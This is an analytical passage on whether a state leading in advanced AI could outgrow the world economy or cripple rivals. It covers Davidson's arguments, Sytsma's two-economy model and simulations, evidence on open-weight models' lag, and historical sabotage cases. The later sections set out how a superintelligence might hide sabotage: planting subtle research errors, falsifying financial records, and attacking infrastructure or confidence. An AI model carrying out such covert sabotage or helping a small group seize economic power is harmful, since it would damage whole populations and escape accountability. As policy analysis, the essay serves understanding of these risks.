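His footnote gives the calculation. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's, so multiplying it by eight would bring it to about 72 per cent of the total. The arithmetic is fine, but the British figures, a rise from 1 to 8 per cent, cover the years from 1500 to 1900. Most of that period came before the industrial revolution, so industry can't explain the whole rise, and rivals have plenty of time to respond to a process that takes four centuries. The argument can work with a much smaller number, since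 tripling American output would be enough to reach half. But Britain never came close to half, and other countries learned to build the same machines.

Davidson also considers a bloc of six economies. He puts the United States at about 25 per cent of world output, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, the United Kingdom at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5. Together they have 50.5 per cent, so losing any one of them would take the bloc below half, unless AI had already made the remaining members richer. China starts with about 20 per cent of world output and would reach two-thirds if its output rose eightfold.

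The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows if it stopped trading. Davidson grants that ending trade would be expensive, and imagines every country losing two-thirds of its output for a while. A leader with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half, and could still outgrow the rest. Since everyone would know this, the leader might get a trade deal that avoided the loss but preserved its advantage. Or it might separate gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a time but never fell.

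He assumes that the break hurts both sides equally. If a leader with 55 per cent lost two-thirds of its output and the others lost only half, its share would fall to about 45 per cent, putting it behind the others combined. He also says that the loss would be brief because the economy would be growing so quickly, but that holds only if growth is already explosive when the break comes. An economy that doubles every year would recover from a two-thirds loss in about 19 months, while one growing at 10 per cent would need more than 11 years.

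### Could the others copy fast enough?

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection, because copying is easier than discovering. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI's mere announcement of its o1 model, with a graph showing that it did better when it had more computing power to work with, helped others to build something similar. (The measured evidence on how fast AI spreads bears on whether an early lead lasts, and it is mixed.)

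The leading country could try to keep its technology at home, but this would go against its own companies' interests. AI is worth most when it has factories, raw materials and workers to direct, and most of those are in other countries. For example, an American company's AI might show German workers how to make robots in German factories, where those robots would build the next generation. The American company and the German manufacturer would both profit, and Germany would learn how to make the robots. The American government would have to forbid many such deals, making its own country poorer in the short run, to gain a larger share of the world economy later.

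Davidson expects a government to do this in only a couple of situations. A small group might seize power and control the economy through obedient AI, or the United States and its allies might extend their existing export controls on chips until authoritarian countries had no access to advanced AI. He thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the world if it made the effort, but is unsure whether it would. He is less sure about diffusion than about anything else in the argument.

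In the comments on his essay, Davidson debated a critic who thought he had overrated the spread of technology. Drawing on Kokotajlo's earlier argument about soft takeoff, the critic said that even if the leader's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still copy it at human speed. They would need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also stop, because AI systems in a data centre would hold the secrets instead of employees who talk or change jobs.

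Davidson replied that the foreigners would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because copiers start with clues such as the finished product. The critic had been imagining followers with no comparable AI, and the two then argued about a follower six months behind.

If progress were extremely fast, a six-month lead could mean a very large gap in capability. The critic forecast that when the leader's AI had sped up research 100-fold, the AI of a project six months behind would not yet match the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that such a gap might make copying too slow. But he expected the burst of progress in AI software to run out eventually, and then the followers' AI would catch up. The followers could still recover if the leader had not had time to build the factories and robots. The critic thought the booms in software and industry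 would overlap, so the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful industry.

Much depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. In his essay, Davidson calculates how fast a single company would have to grow to outgrow the rest of the world. He generously assumes that it starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion elsewhere, and has nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. Its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in time. Davidson estimates one doubling a year just after AGI, and he would bet against the company. He later said its chances were better if the nine months began after the burst of software progress.

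A country would need far less. If the United States has a quarter of the world's physical capital, it has to triple that capital to match everyone else. At one doubling a year, this takes about 19 months if the other countries don't grow. That is longer than the six-month lead Davidson and his critic were discussing, but not wildly longer, and fast enough doubling would bring it down to six months. Neither has evidence for how fast robots would multiply, because no self-replicating robots exist.

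They also disagreed about bargaining power. Davidson thought a company such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits, since it could wait six months and deal with the second-best AI company. The critic expected the leader to buy out ASML's suppliers, hire its staff or steal its designs. Davidson doubted that this would save much time, because ASML's equipment is the product of years of work by its suppliers. By the end, he thought the critic's best argument was that the leader might sabotage other countries' AI projects, leaving ASML with no other company to wait for. Sabotage would be a powerful strategy, but the leader would lose the main advantage of outgrowing the world, which is not having to attack anyone.

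### Would the winners turn on one another?

Davidson's last objection is that countries might refuse to join a winning bloc because some of its members could later outgrow the rest. Suppose 100 people each own an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who expected this might refuse to join the first bloc, even though they would gain from it initially.

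He gives four reasons why this might not stop them. They might take the risk, as people do when they join a coup. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together. AI might let them make promises they couldn't break. And if the winner is one country, its government can prevent half its economy from breaking away. He finds the second and fourth reasons the most convincing.

The reply about governments is more convincing than the one about ideology. The United States would have almost half the output of Davidson's bloc of allies, so it would need only one partner with a modest economy to form a majority within the bloc. Canada or Japan would have to trust the Americans never to try this. A shared belief in democracy is some reason for trust, but the allies would be joining a project whose purpose was to make other countries economically irrelevant.

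### Energy and materials in space

Davidson's second argument doesn't depend on superexponential growth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that learned to collect the rest could in principle raise its output a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. If one country seized nearly all of these resources, everyone else's output would be tiny by comparison.

But it's hard to see how a country could seize nearly all of them without already being far ahead. If the United States had 60 per cent of world output, other countries would have the other 40 per cent and every reason to send their own machines into space. Each country would naturally take a share of space roughly equal to its share of the economy on Earth, so nobody's relative position would change. Davidson thinks a winner-takes-all race is possible, though he doesn't claim to know. Perhaps the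 first arrivals could claim the best places and keep others out, or the leader could convincingly promise to leave other countries alone. A state that appropriated any part of space would, however, break the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

Space could do much more for a country that already dominated the world economy, because it could make that country's lead last. Suppose the leader produced 90 per cent of world output because it had better technology. Technology probably has limits, and once the leader reached them, other countries would keep learning until they caught up. But if the leader had meanwhile taken 90 per cent of the solar system's energy and materials, the others could learn everything it knew and still have only a tenth of the resources.

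## Does an early lead in AI widen or fade?

A country can outgrow the rest of the world only if the others don't catch up first, and in the past they usually have. Britain banned the export of much of its industrial machinery and forbade skilled craftsmen to emigrate, but other countries still caught up. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when a lead in AGI would grow rather than shrink.

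Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" for a situation in which economic feedback widens an early lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. A large lead is not enough, since it may be shrinking. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, a decisive economic advantage doesn't depend on an overwhelming technology, and it can grow from a modest lead if the leader can use each year's advantage to gain a bigger one the next year.

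The model shows that this could happen under many assumptions, but it can't show that it is likely. The evidence up to late 2026 seems closer to a race in which the followers stay a few months behind.

### A model of two rival economies

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which can be single countries or blocs. AI can replace human workers completely in both. Sytsma compares how good their AI technology is, how widely they deploy it, how much hardware they have to run it on, and how much other capital they own, such as factories.

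He measures each gap as the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means that the two are equal, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. In slightly simplified notation, the gap in income per person is

y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z)

where k is the gap in capital, x the gap in technology, z the gap in deployment, and α the share of income that goes to capital, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If the leader's technology were twice as good and everything else were equal, its income would be about 60 per cent higher. Better technology also makes investment more profitable, so the leader would build more factories until its income was twice the follower's. In half of the simulations this happens at once, and in the other half it takes years.

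Three more equations give the yearly change in each of the other gaps, with h for hardware:

change in x = φ + λ₁x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

change in z = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × (the amount by which z exceeds h, if any)

change in h = ψ + μy + λ₃h

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary advantages in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
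| λ₁ | How the technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI helps to improve it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How strongly higher income speeds up investment in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

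A negative λ means a gap tends to close, for example because the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, half the gap would disappear in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λ₁ means the technology gap widens by itself, because the leader uses its better AI to make still better AI. The first equation uses the smaller of z and h because a country learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run.

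Some of the ranges are based on evidence. The lower end for λ₁ comes from studies of how quickly research results lose value, and the range for λ₂ comes from the spread of smartphones. The upper end for λ₁ starts from estimates of how much automated research would speed up AI software, but Sytsma also has to assume that half of the progress in software matters and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after copying. He has no precedent for β and ρ, so he tests values ranging from no effect to a very strong one.

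### Three ways for a lead to grow

**Intelligence explosion.** If λ₁ is positive, the technology gap grows faster as it gets larger. At the top of the range, 0.5, this effect alone doubles the gap about every 17 months. Because the gap is measured as a logarithm, doubling it squares the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's. A leader with twice the follower's technology would have four times as much after 17 months, then 16 times, and 256 times after a little more than four years.

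**Deployment flywheel.** A lead can also grow when λ₁ is negative. Widespread use of AI produces experience and data that improve it, and better AI is worth using more widely. If hardware is plentiful, the lead widens when

βρ > λ₁λ₂

The left side is the strength of this loop, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, the right side is 0.04, so the condition holds even if β and ρ are each only slightly above 0.2. But a country that deploys AI this quickly soon runs short of chips, data centres or electricity, and then the condition no longer applies.

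**Reinvestment in hardware.** When hardware is scarce, the richer country can buy more of it, run more AI, learn more from it and become richer still. If capital adjusts quickly, the lead widens when

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

With β at 0.5 and both λ₁ and λ₃ at −0.2, the lead grows if μ is 0.1 and fades if μ is 0.01. Sytsma matches the highest value of μ to putting an extra 10 per cent of national output into AI hardware every year, which he compares to wartime mobilisation. In this model, a hardware shortage slows the leader but can also keep the follower out.

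### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each value at random from its range. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it pulled ahead for reasons outside the model. After that, its temporary advantages faded and the feedback took over. He counted how often the lead would eventually disappear and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

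| Head start | Lead fades: fast capital | Lead fades: slow capital | 100-fold gap: fast capital | 100-fold gap: slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start had little effect on whether a lead faded, but it made extreme gaps more common. About half the runs (2,024) reached a 100-fold gap, and 1,942 of these (96 per cent) had an intelligence explosion. Of the other 82, reinvestment in hardware produced 80 and the deployment flywheel only two. In another 28 per cent of runs the lead was growing, but so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

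Sytsma says these results aren't forecasts. They don't imply an even chance of economic dominance, because they depend on how he drew λ₁. He gave every value between −0.30 and 0.50 the same chance, so about 2,500 runs, or 62 per cent, assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. About 78 per cent of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5 per cent of the 1,500 or so runs without an intelligence explosion.

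The headline share therefore depends mostly on the probability of an intelligence explosion, which is an input to the model. With all of Sytsma's other ranges unchanged, the same runs give a 13 per cent chance of a 100-fold gap if that probability is set at 10 per cent, and about 70 per cent if it is set at 90 per cent.

Between 40 and 60 per cent of the report's simulations reached the 100-fold gap when an AI lead was assumed to reinforce itself for 20 years. Without that assumption, about 95 per cent fell short. A shorter essay summarising the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, concludes from the first result that a decisive advantage doesn't require exceptional assumptions, but a lead that reinforces itself for 20 years is an exceptional assumption. The report does establish the narrower point that such dominance is possible without an intelligence explosion.

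Two other features of the model favour the leader. First, the gap between the countries can grow forever. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, some of these gaps would stop growing at a very large but finite size. Second, one country gets all the temporary advantages. No run starts with one country ahead in AI models and the other ahead in power stations or in putting AI to work, though that may be closer to the actual position of the United States and China.

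### Could the follower still recover?

Sytsma took the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap, returned to the point when the leader's income was five times the follower's, and changed the model to represent a policy against the leader. One policy, "full-stack denial", represents controls on chips and infrastructure that slow both the leader's research and its expansion. Another, "ecosystem containment", keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for instance through technical standards or rules on government purchasing.

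Strong denial kept the 100-fold gap from opening within the 20 years in 11.5 per cent of the runs with an intelligence explosion and in 92.8 per cent of the others. Strong containment did so in 0.8 and 19.3 per cent, respectively. Where denial failed, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in the explosion runs and 6.9 years in the rest.

The contrast is large enough to take seriously, but the 92.8 per cent figure rests on only about 80 runs. The 11.5 per cent figure also reflects how mild even the strong policy is. It lowers λ₁ by 0.06, so a leader that starts at 0.30 still has 0.24, and its lead continues to reinforce itself. A follower that stopped the leader's research altogether would do much better, but the model doesn't include a way for a country with a fifth of the leader's income to do that, or to impose the milder controls.

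Sytsma's main advice is that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the explosion runs, where strong denial worked about 25 per cent of the time if it began early. It fits the other runs less well, because force clearly mattered there too. Even at a five-fold gap, strong denial worked in 92.8 per cent of them and weak denial in only 30.1 per cent.

The follower's main problem may be telling whether the lead is growing or fading, rather than a lack of time, because the two can look alike in the early years. According to the shorter essay, the median run with an intelligence explosion took about 10 years to reach a 100-fold gap, which is a long time in politics, though some runs took only three. The median for the other routes was about 14.5 years.

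### What the model leaves out

The model includes only one kind of good, with no ordinary trade between the two economies and no third countries or alliances. Its parameters stay the same for 20 years, and it assumes that AI does what its operators want. Sytsma also checked what happens if AI is an imperfect substitute for people. Decisive advantages remain possible in that case, though their timing and size would probably change.

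The most important omission for this scenario is the difference between income and power. Sytsma says explicitly that a decisive economic advantage doesn't mean the leader can force others to obey. The American economy is already something like 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, and the United States has been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. A 100-fold gap would still be a huge advantage, because a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output every year.

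### How far behind are the followers?

Most of the evidence on whether an early lead widens or fades compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The best closed models are American and most of the leading open-weight ones are Chinese, so the gap between the two kinds is a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China.

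The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. It at first found that the best open-weight models were three months behind the leading models on average, then put the lag at four months for the period since January 2026. The gap rose from about 7 index points to 8, which is too small a change to show that the lead is widening.

The lag is a little longer in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers a longer period and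 more subjects, found that the gap had narrowed in two years to between four and eight months.

So the lag is a matter of months, and it has either shrunk or stayed about the same. This is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion confined to the leader. But a few months can matter. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and The Decoder reported that the model was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, though it beat GLM-5.2.

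To compete economically, a follower may only need a model that is good enough to sell. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model for economically valuable work in early 2025. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks, such as programming, that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If that's right, competition should hold down the leaders' profits and leave them less to reinvest in hardware.

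Followers keep up partly by copying. In distillation, a developer asks a rival's model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It* (Patterson and Mallaby), Mallaby puts this year's private investment in AI infrastructure at $700–800 billion in the United States and just over $150 billion in China, with perhaps another $60 billion from the Chinese government. But if an American company pays experts in materials science to help train a model, a Chinese company can get much of the benefit by questioning that model. Mallaby compares distillation to DVD piracy, which was also hard to stop.

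Distillation works only if the leader lets outsiders use its model. A government that kept a superintelligence for its own use would prevent this, leaving its rivals to rely on spies, leaks and their own research. Today's short lag is therefore a poor guide to how quickly they would catch up with a secret system. But secrecy would cost the country the income from selling the system.

The American lead in hardware is larger and harder to copy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025. The underlying data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the true share could be quite different. China has the advantage in electricity. It generates twice as much as the United States, according to the Council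 on Foreign Relations article *AI's Economic Winners*.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Anthropic's own figures show AI doing a rapidly growing share of its AI research. The company said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. It said in a September post that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

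OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its system could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities and, according to Help Net Security, had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Outside the AI companies, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

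There is no sign yet that automated research has doubled the pace of progress for a sustained period. On Epoch AI's index, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose at about 16 points a year, while the share of research done by AI grew many times over. Progress on the index did speed up by about 90 per cent around April 2024, but AI was writing very little of Anthropic's code then, so automated research is unlikely to have been the cause.

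Automation may be having an effect even if the pace of AI progress is steady. Companies have been training their leading models with four to five times as much computing power each year as the year before, and if each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI's help may be keeping progress from slowing. Automating coding may also do little to speed up research if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

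Even if progress did double, λ₁ might not be positive, because it describes the gap between two countries and the follower would have AI researchers too. Epoch's figure of 7 or 8 points measures that gap more directly than anything a company reports about its own code, and a rise to 15 or 20 points would be much better evidence of a runaway lead.

### Does the inventor gain most?

A paper by the Council of Economic Advisers is named after the "Great Divergence", in which the countries that industrialised grew much richer than those that didn't. The Council asks whether AI could cause a second divergence, and finds the United States ahead on most measures of investment and performance, with China second and the European Union third. The paper is partly an argument for the Trump administration's policies, and it mostly leaves out AGI.

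The forecasts it collects for less capable AI range from a 1 per cent rise in output to more than 45 per cent. It claims that AI investment has already ruled out the lowest of them by raising American output at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in early 2025. That doesn't follow, because building a data centre adds to output while construction lasts, but the forecasts are about what AI will do once it is running.

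Even if the high forecasts are right, one country would not dominate. For AI that replaces only part of human labour, the top of the range is a 45 per cent rise in output over ten years. If the United States gained that much and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would go from a quarter to about a third.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that the country that invents a technology will necessarily gain the most from it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through their whole economies. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the stronger economy because its factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts much more widely. Japan led in parts of the electronics industry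 in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, which put computers to use in more kinds of business.

Ding explains these differences mainly by skills. A few brilliant inventors can give a country an early lead, but ordinary firms need large numbers of competent engineers to adapt an invention to their own work. That adaptation takes decades, and a country can do it well with technology invented elsewhere.

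CFR similarly argues that a country's ability to use AI is fairly independent of its ability to develop it. In a Microsoft study of the second half of 2025, the United States ranked 24th in the share of people using generative AI, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. The European Central Bank surveyed more than 5,000 firms in late 2025 and found that 27 per cent did not use AI, 33 per cent used it infrequently, and only 7 per cent used it significantly. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the share of US firms using AI to produce goods or services grew from under 4 per cent in 2023 to about 10 per cent in September 2025.

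Counting users can mislead, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes counts as much as someone who uses it to redesign a factory. Bottlenecks can also hold back firms that use AI heavily. Mallaby guesses that if a bank's programmers produce twice as much code but managers approve it no faster, the bank's total output rises by only about 10 per cent. Rivals don't need to match the leading country's latest model to keep up while its firms are taking years to reorganise around the previous one.

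It isn't clear which country diffusion favours. The shorter *Decisive Economic Advantage* essay says China has proven that it can deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale, and suggests that this could give it an advantage even without the best models. Ding argues that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. Both could be right, because a government can build power stations and data centres quickly without getting millions of small firms to use them well.

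Ding's history covers only three industrial revolutions, and in all of them people had to learn to use the new machines. AGI might remove that requirement. A system that could do any engineer's job could also install itself in thousands of factories at once and train or replace their staff. A country with few engineers would then have as many AI engineers as its hardware could run. In Sytsma's terms, ρ would be high and the hardware gap would matter more than the skills gap, which would favour whoever had the most chips and electricity.

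## How could a state use AI to sabotage a rival's economy?

A leading country that couldn't outgrow its rivals fast enough could try to slow them down. Governments have long sabotaged one another's factories, currencies and power grids, and AI already speeds up some of that work. But no known campaign has held back a large economy for years. To do that, a campaign would have to be much bigger than any in the past and stay hidden much longer, and even a superintelligence might not manage both.

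### How much damage would matter?

NotPetya is often called the most expensive cyberattack in history. According to the American and British governments, Russian military intelligence released this destructive program in June 2017. It reached Ukrainian firms through an update to widely used accounting software, made the data on their computers unrecoverable, and then spread around the world. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $250–300 million. The most commonly cited estimate of the total, about $10 billion, came from the White House. The attack also hit Russian firms, including the state-controlled oil company Rosneft.

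That $10 billion was about 0.01 per cent of world output in 2017. But if a saboteur held a rival's growth to 1 per cent a year instead of 3, after 20 years the rival would be about a third poorer than it would otherwise have been (1.01²⁰ ÷ 1.03²⁰ ≈ 0.68).

To do this to a country with an output of $20 trillion, roughly China's, the saboteur would have to remove $400 billion of output in the first year, about 40 times the damage NotPetya caused. The comparison is rough because repair costs and lost output aren't quite the same. By the twentieth year, the gap would be nearly $12 trillion. If output recovered as soon as each attack ended, the saboteur would need to cause almost 1,200 times NotPetya's damage in that year alone.

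Economies tend to recover. Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) that most Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War regained their relative size within about 15 years. To do lasting harm, a saboteur would have to damage something that builds up over time, such as research, investment or skills.

Even sabotage on this scale wouldn't make the leader dominant by itself. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of world output. After 20 years its share would be:

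| | Others grow at 3% | Others grow at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Leader grows at 3% | 25% | 33% |
| Leader grows at 7% | 42% | 51% |

The leader passes half of world output only if it both grows very fast and holds back every other country. If it grew at 3 per cent and held back only one rival, with a fifth of world output, its share would rise only to about 27 per cent. But its economy would go from 1.25 to 1.85 times the size of the rival's.

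Sabotage would be far more useful if AI made growth explosive. If output in the leading economies doubled every year, delaying a rival by one year would halve its size relative to the leader. That would set the rival back more than the whole 20-year campaign would.

### Infrastructure and production

In February 2024 American security agencies and their allies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In some cases the hackers had kept their access for at least five years. The agencies inferred that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war, partly because the targets had little value for spying. China denied involvement.

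The attacks that did cut off electricity caused short outages. In December 2015, hackers whom Ukraine and the United States link to Russia cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours, until crews restored it by operating equipment manually. A second attack a year later cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

Such attacks are slow to prepare because every power station or factory has its own mix of equipment, which the attacker has to study. A superintelligence could study thousands of sites at once. In ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, the commander of the US Air Force's cyber forces, says current AI has already cut reconnaissance and attack development from months or years to minutes and seconds. He was arguing for a new defence strategy and gave no measurements.

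A superintelligence might also be much better at choosing what to break. If a complicated economy depends on many weak links, as Jones argues, an attacker who understood how they fit together could do great damage by breaking a few. Pruet and colleagues describe "trap" structures, in which a move looks attractive and turns out badly only several decisions later, and give the reorganisation of logistics as a classic example. If one side can plan further ahead, it can set traps that the other can't see. This suggests that a state with the lead in AI might sabotage a rival by steering it into relying on a supply route or a type of machine that would fail years later, without breaking into anything.

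*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a more violent possibility, an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy all of a country's critical infrastructure. The paper calls this weapon "subnuclear" because the victim would still have its nuclear weapons, but the victim might well use them in response. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States reserved the right to consider a nuclear response to a major non-nuclear attack on civilian infrastructure.

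Sabotage meant to avoid war would have to be milder, and repair crews would then do the most to limit its effects. Software can't override every mechanical safety device, and operators can run many systems by hand. Physical damage lasts longer than a shutdown, because some heavy electrical equipment takes more than a year to replace, but it leaves wreckage for investigators to examine.

### Payments, records and market confidence

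During the Second World War, the SS forced about 140 concentration camp prisoners to forge British banknotes in a scheme called Operation Bernhard. An earlier version of the plan was to drop forged notes over Britain to destroy confidence in the pound. The prisoners made notes with a face value of roughly £135 million, but only a minority were good enough to pass easily. The SS mostly used the forgeries to buy supplies and pay agents. The pound survived, though the Bank of England stopped issuing notes larger than £5 in 1943 and later redesigned the £5 note.

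Money today consists mainly of electronic records. A saboteur who made those records unreliable would do more harm than a forger, since people who didn't know what they owned would stop lending and paying. Banks would quickly notice crude changes because they keep copies and check their accounts against one another's. A superintelligence might be able to keep several sets of false records consistent, which is very hard for a human team. Paper contracts, customers who remember their balances, and records in institutions it hadn't reached could still expose the false records.

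Confidence is easier to damage than records, but it often recovers. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. The American stock market lost about $136 billion within minutes, and regained it almost as quickly when the agency denied the story. A more effective campaign would combine false reports with real failures, so that the rival could not truthfully deny everything.

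The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024, which predates the present AI models, found that the most extreme losses from cyber incidents had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. The trend is a warning, but a loss of that size is still small for a national economy. The report found no major bank run caused by a cyberattack, though smaller American banks had modest deposit outflows after attacks.

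Financial officials evidently take the risk from AI models seriously. FedScoop reports that Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, told senators in April 2026 that the central bank should be forward-looking about models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the voluntary testing that Trump ordered in June as "a very good balance between innovation and safety". Neither official estimated the probability or likely size of a crisis in these remarks.

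Governments also have strong remedies for panic. Central banks can lend to banks that have lost deposits, and regulators can close markets while investigators work out what happened. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed every American bank, and when they began to reopen, depositors brought much of their cash back. Such measures work only if people believe the government when it says the banks are safe. A superintelligence could do more damage by undermining that belief than by attacking any one bank.

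### Industrial secrets

A company whose secrets are stolen can still make its product, and suffers only if the thief competes with it or stops buying from it. American Superconductor, which made control systems for wind turbines, lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs after its largest customer, the Chinese firm Sinovel, stole its software. The loss was tiny for the United States as a whole. An American jury convicted Sinovel in 2018.

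A state that led in AI would have particular reason to steal the few things it couldn't make for itself. If it stole ASML's designs, for example, the Netherlands would lose money and, more importantly, much of its bargaining power.

AI might let a state learn some of a rival's secrets without stealing them. Pruet and colleagues distinguish "social" secrets, such as what ministers said in a meeting, from "technological" ones, which concern how the physical world works. A clever enough person or AI could rediscover a technological secret, as outsiders did when they independently invented public-key cryptography, which British intelligence had kept secret for years. Pruet and colleagues also think AI might infer some social secrets from patterns in public information. A rival could lose secrets in these ways even with perfect guards and loyal staff, and might never know.

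But a state that stole the designs for ASML's machines would still lack much of what ASML's suppliers know, because that knowledge is in their workers' skills and habits. A superintelligence might work out the missing steps from physics and a lot of experiments, but the experiments would take time, and a company that keeps improving its product could stay ahead of the thief.

### Research and product quality

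Hidden degradation is the kind of sabotage that best fits the arithmetic of growth. It is also the hardest to notice.

The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a program that researchers discovered in 2010 and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing their operators normal readings. Centrifuges of that type often broke down, so bad engineering was a natural explanation for the failures. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced the destroyed machines, and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. The program also spread to about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, which helped expose it.

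Another method is to plant flaws in the technology a rival copies. In the early 1980s a Soviet officer gave French intelligence a list of technologies that the Soviet Union wanted to steal, and the CIA arranged for it to receive flawed versions. Gus Weiss, the White House official who proposed the operation, later wrote that defective chips ended up in military equipment and that false plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The evidence for this is largely his own account. A more famous claim, that doctored software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, remains disputed.

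A state that leads in AI could plant errors in the designs, data or software that followers copy to catch up. This would slow them down and make them suspicious of everything else they obtained. They could also spend their own money building defective factories from the flawed designs.

A superintelligence could tailor errors to thousands of projects, keeping each small enough to look like ordinary failure. Most drug candidates fail, and many experiments don't work the first time. If the failure rate in a country's laboratories rose from 90 to 95 per cent, few people would investigate, but the number of successes would halve.

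If improvements in technology add 2 percentage points a year to a rival's growth and a saboteur spoils half of them, the rival's growth falls by 1 point. To reduce it by 2 points, as in the 20-year example, the saboteur would have to stop technical progress altogether or do a lot of other damage. This would be hard to hide, because the rival's scientists would see foreign laboratories succeeding with methods that kept failing at home.

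That comparison with other countries is the strongest protection against this kind of sabotage. Sabotage can also be exposed when independent laboratories repeat important experiments, customers find that a product breaks, or engineers test equipment that has never been connected to a network. But once a country discovers one hidden campaign, it has to recheck years of results, including many that nobody interfered with, and the checking could cost more than the original errors.

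### Public trust in institutions

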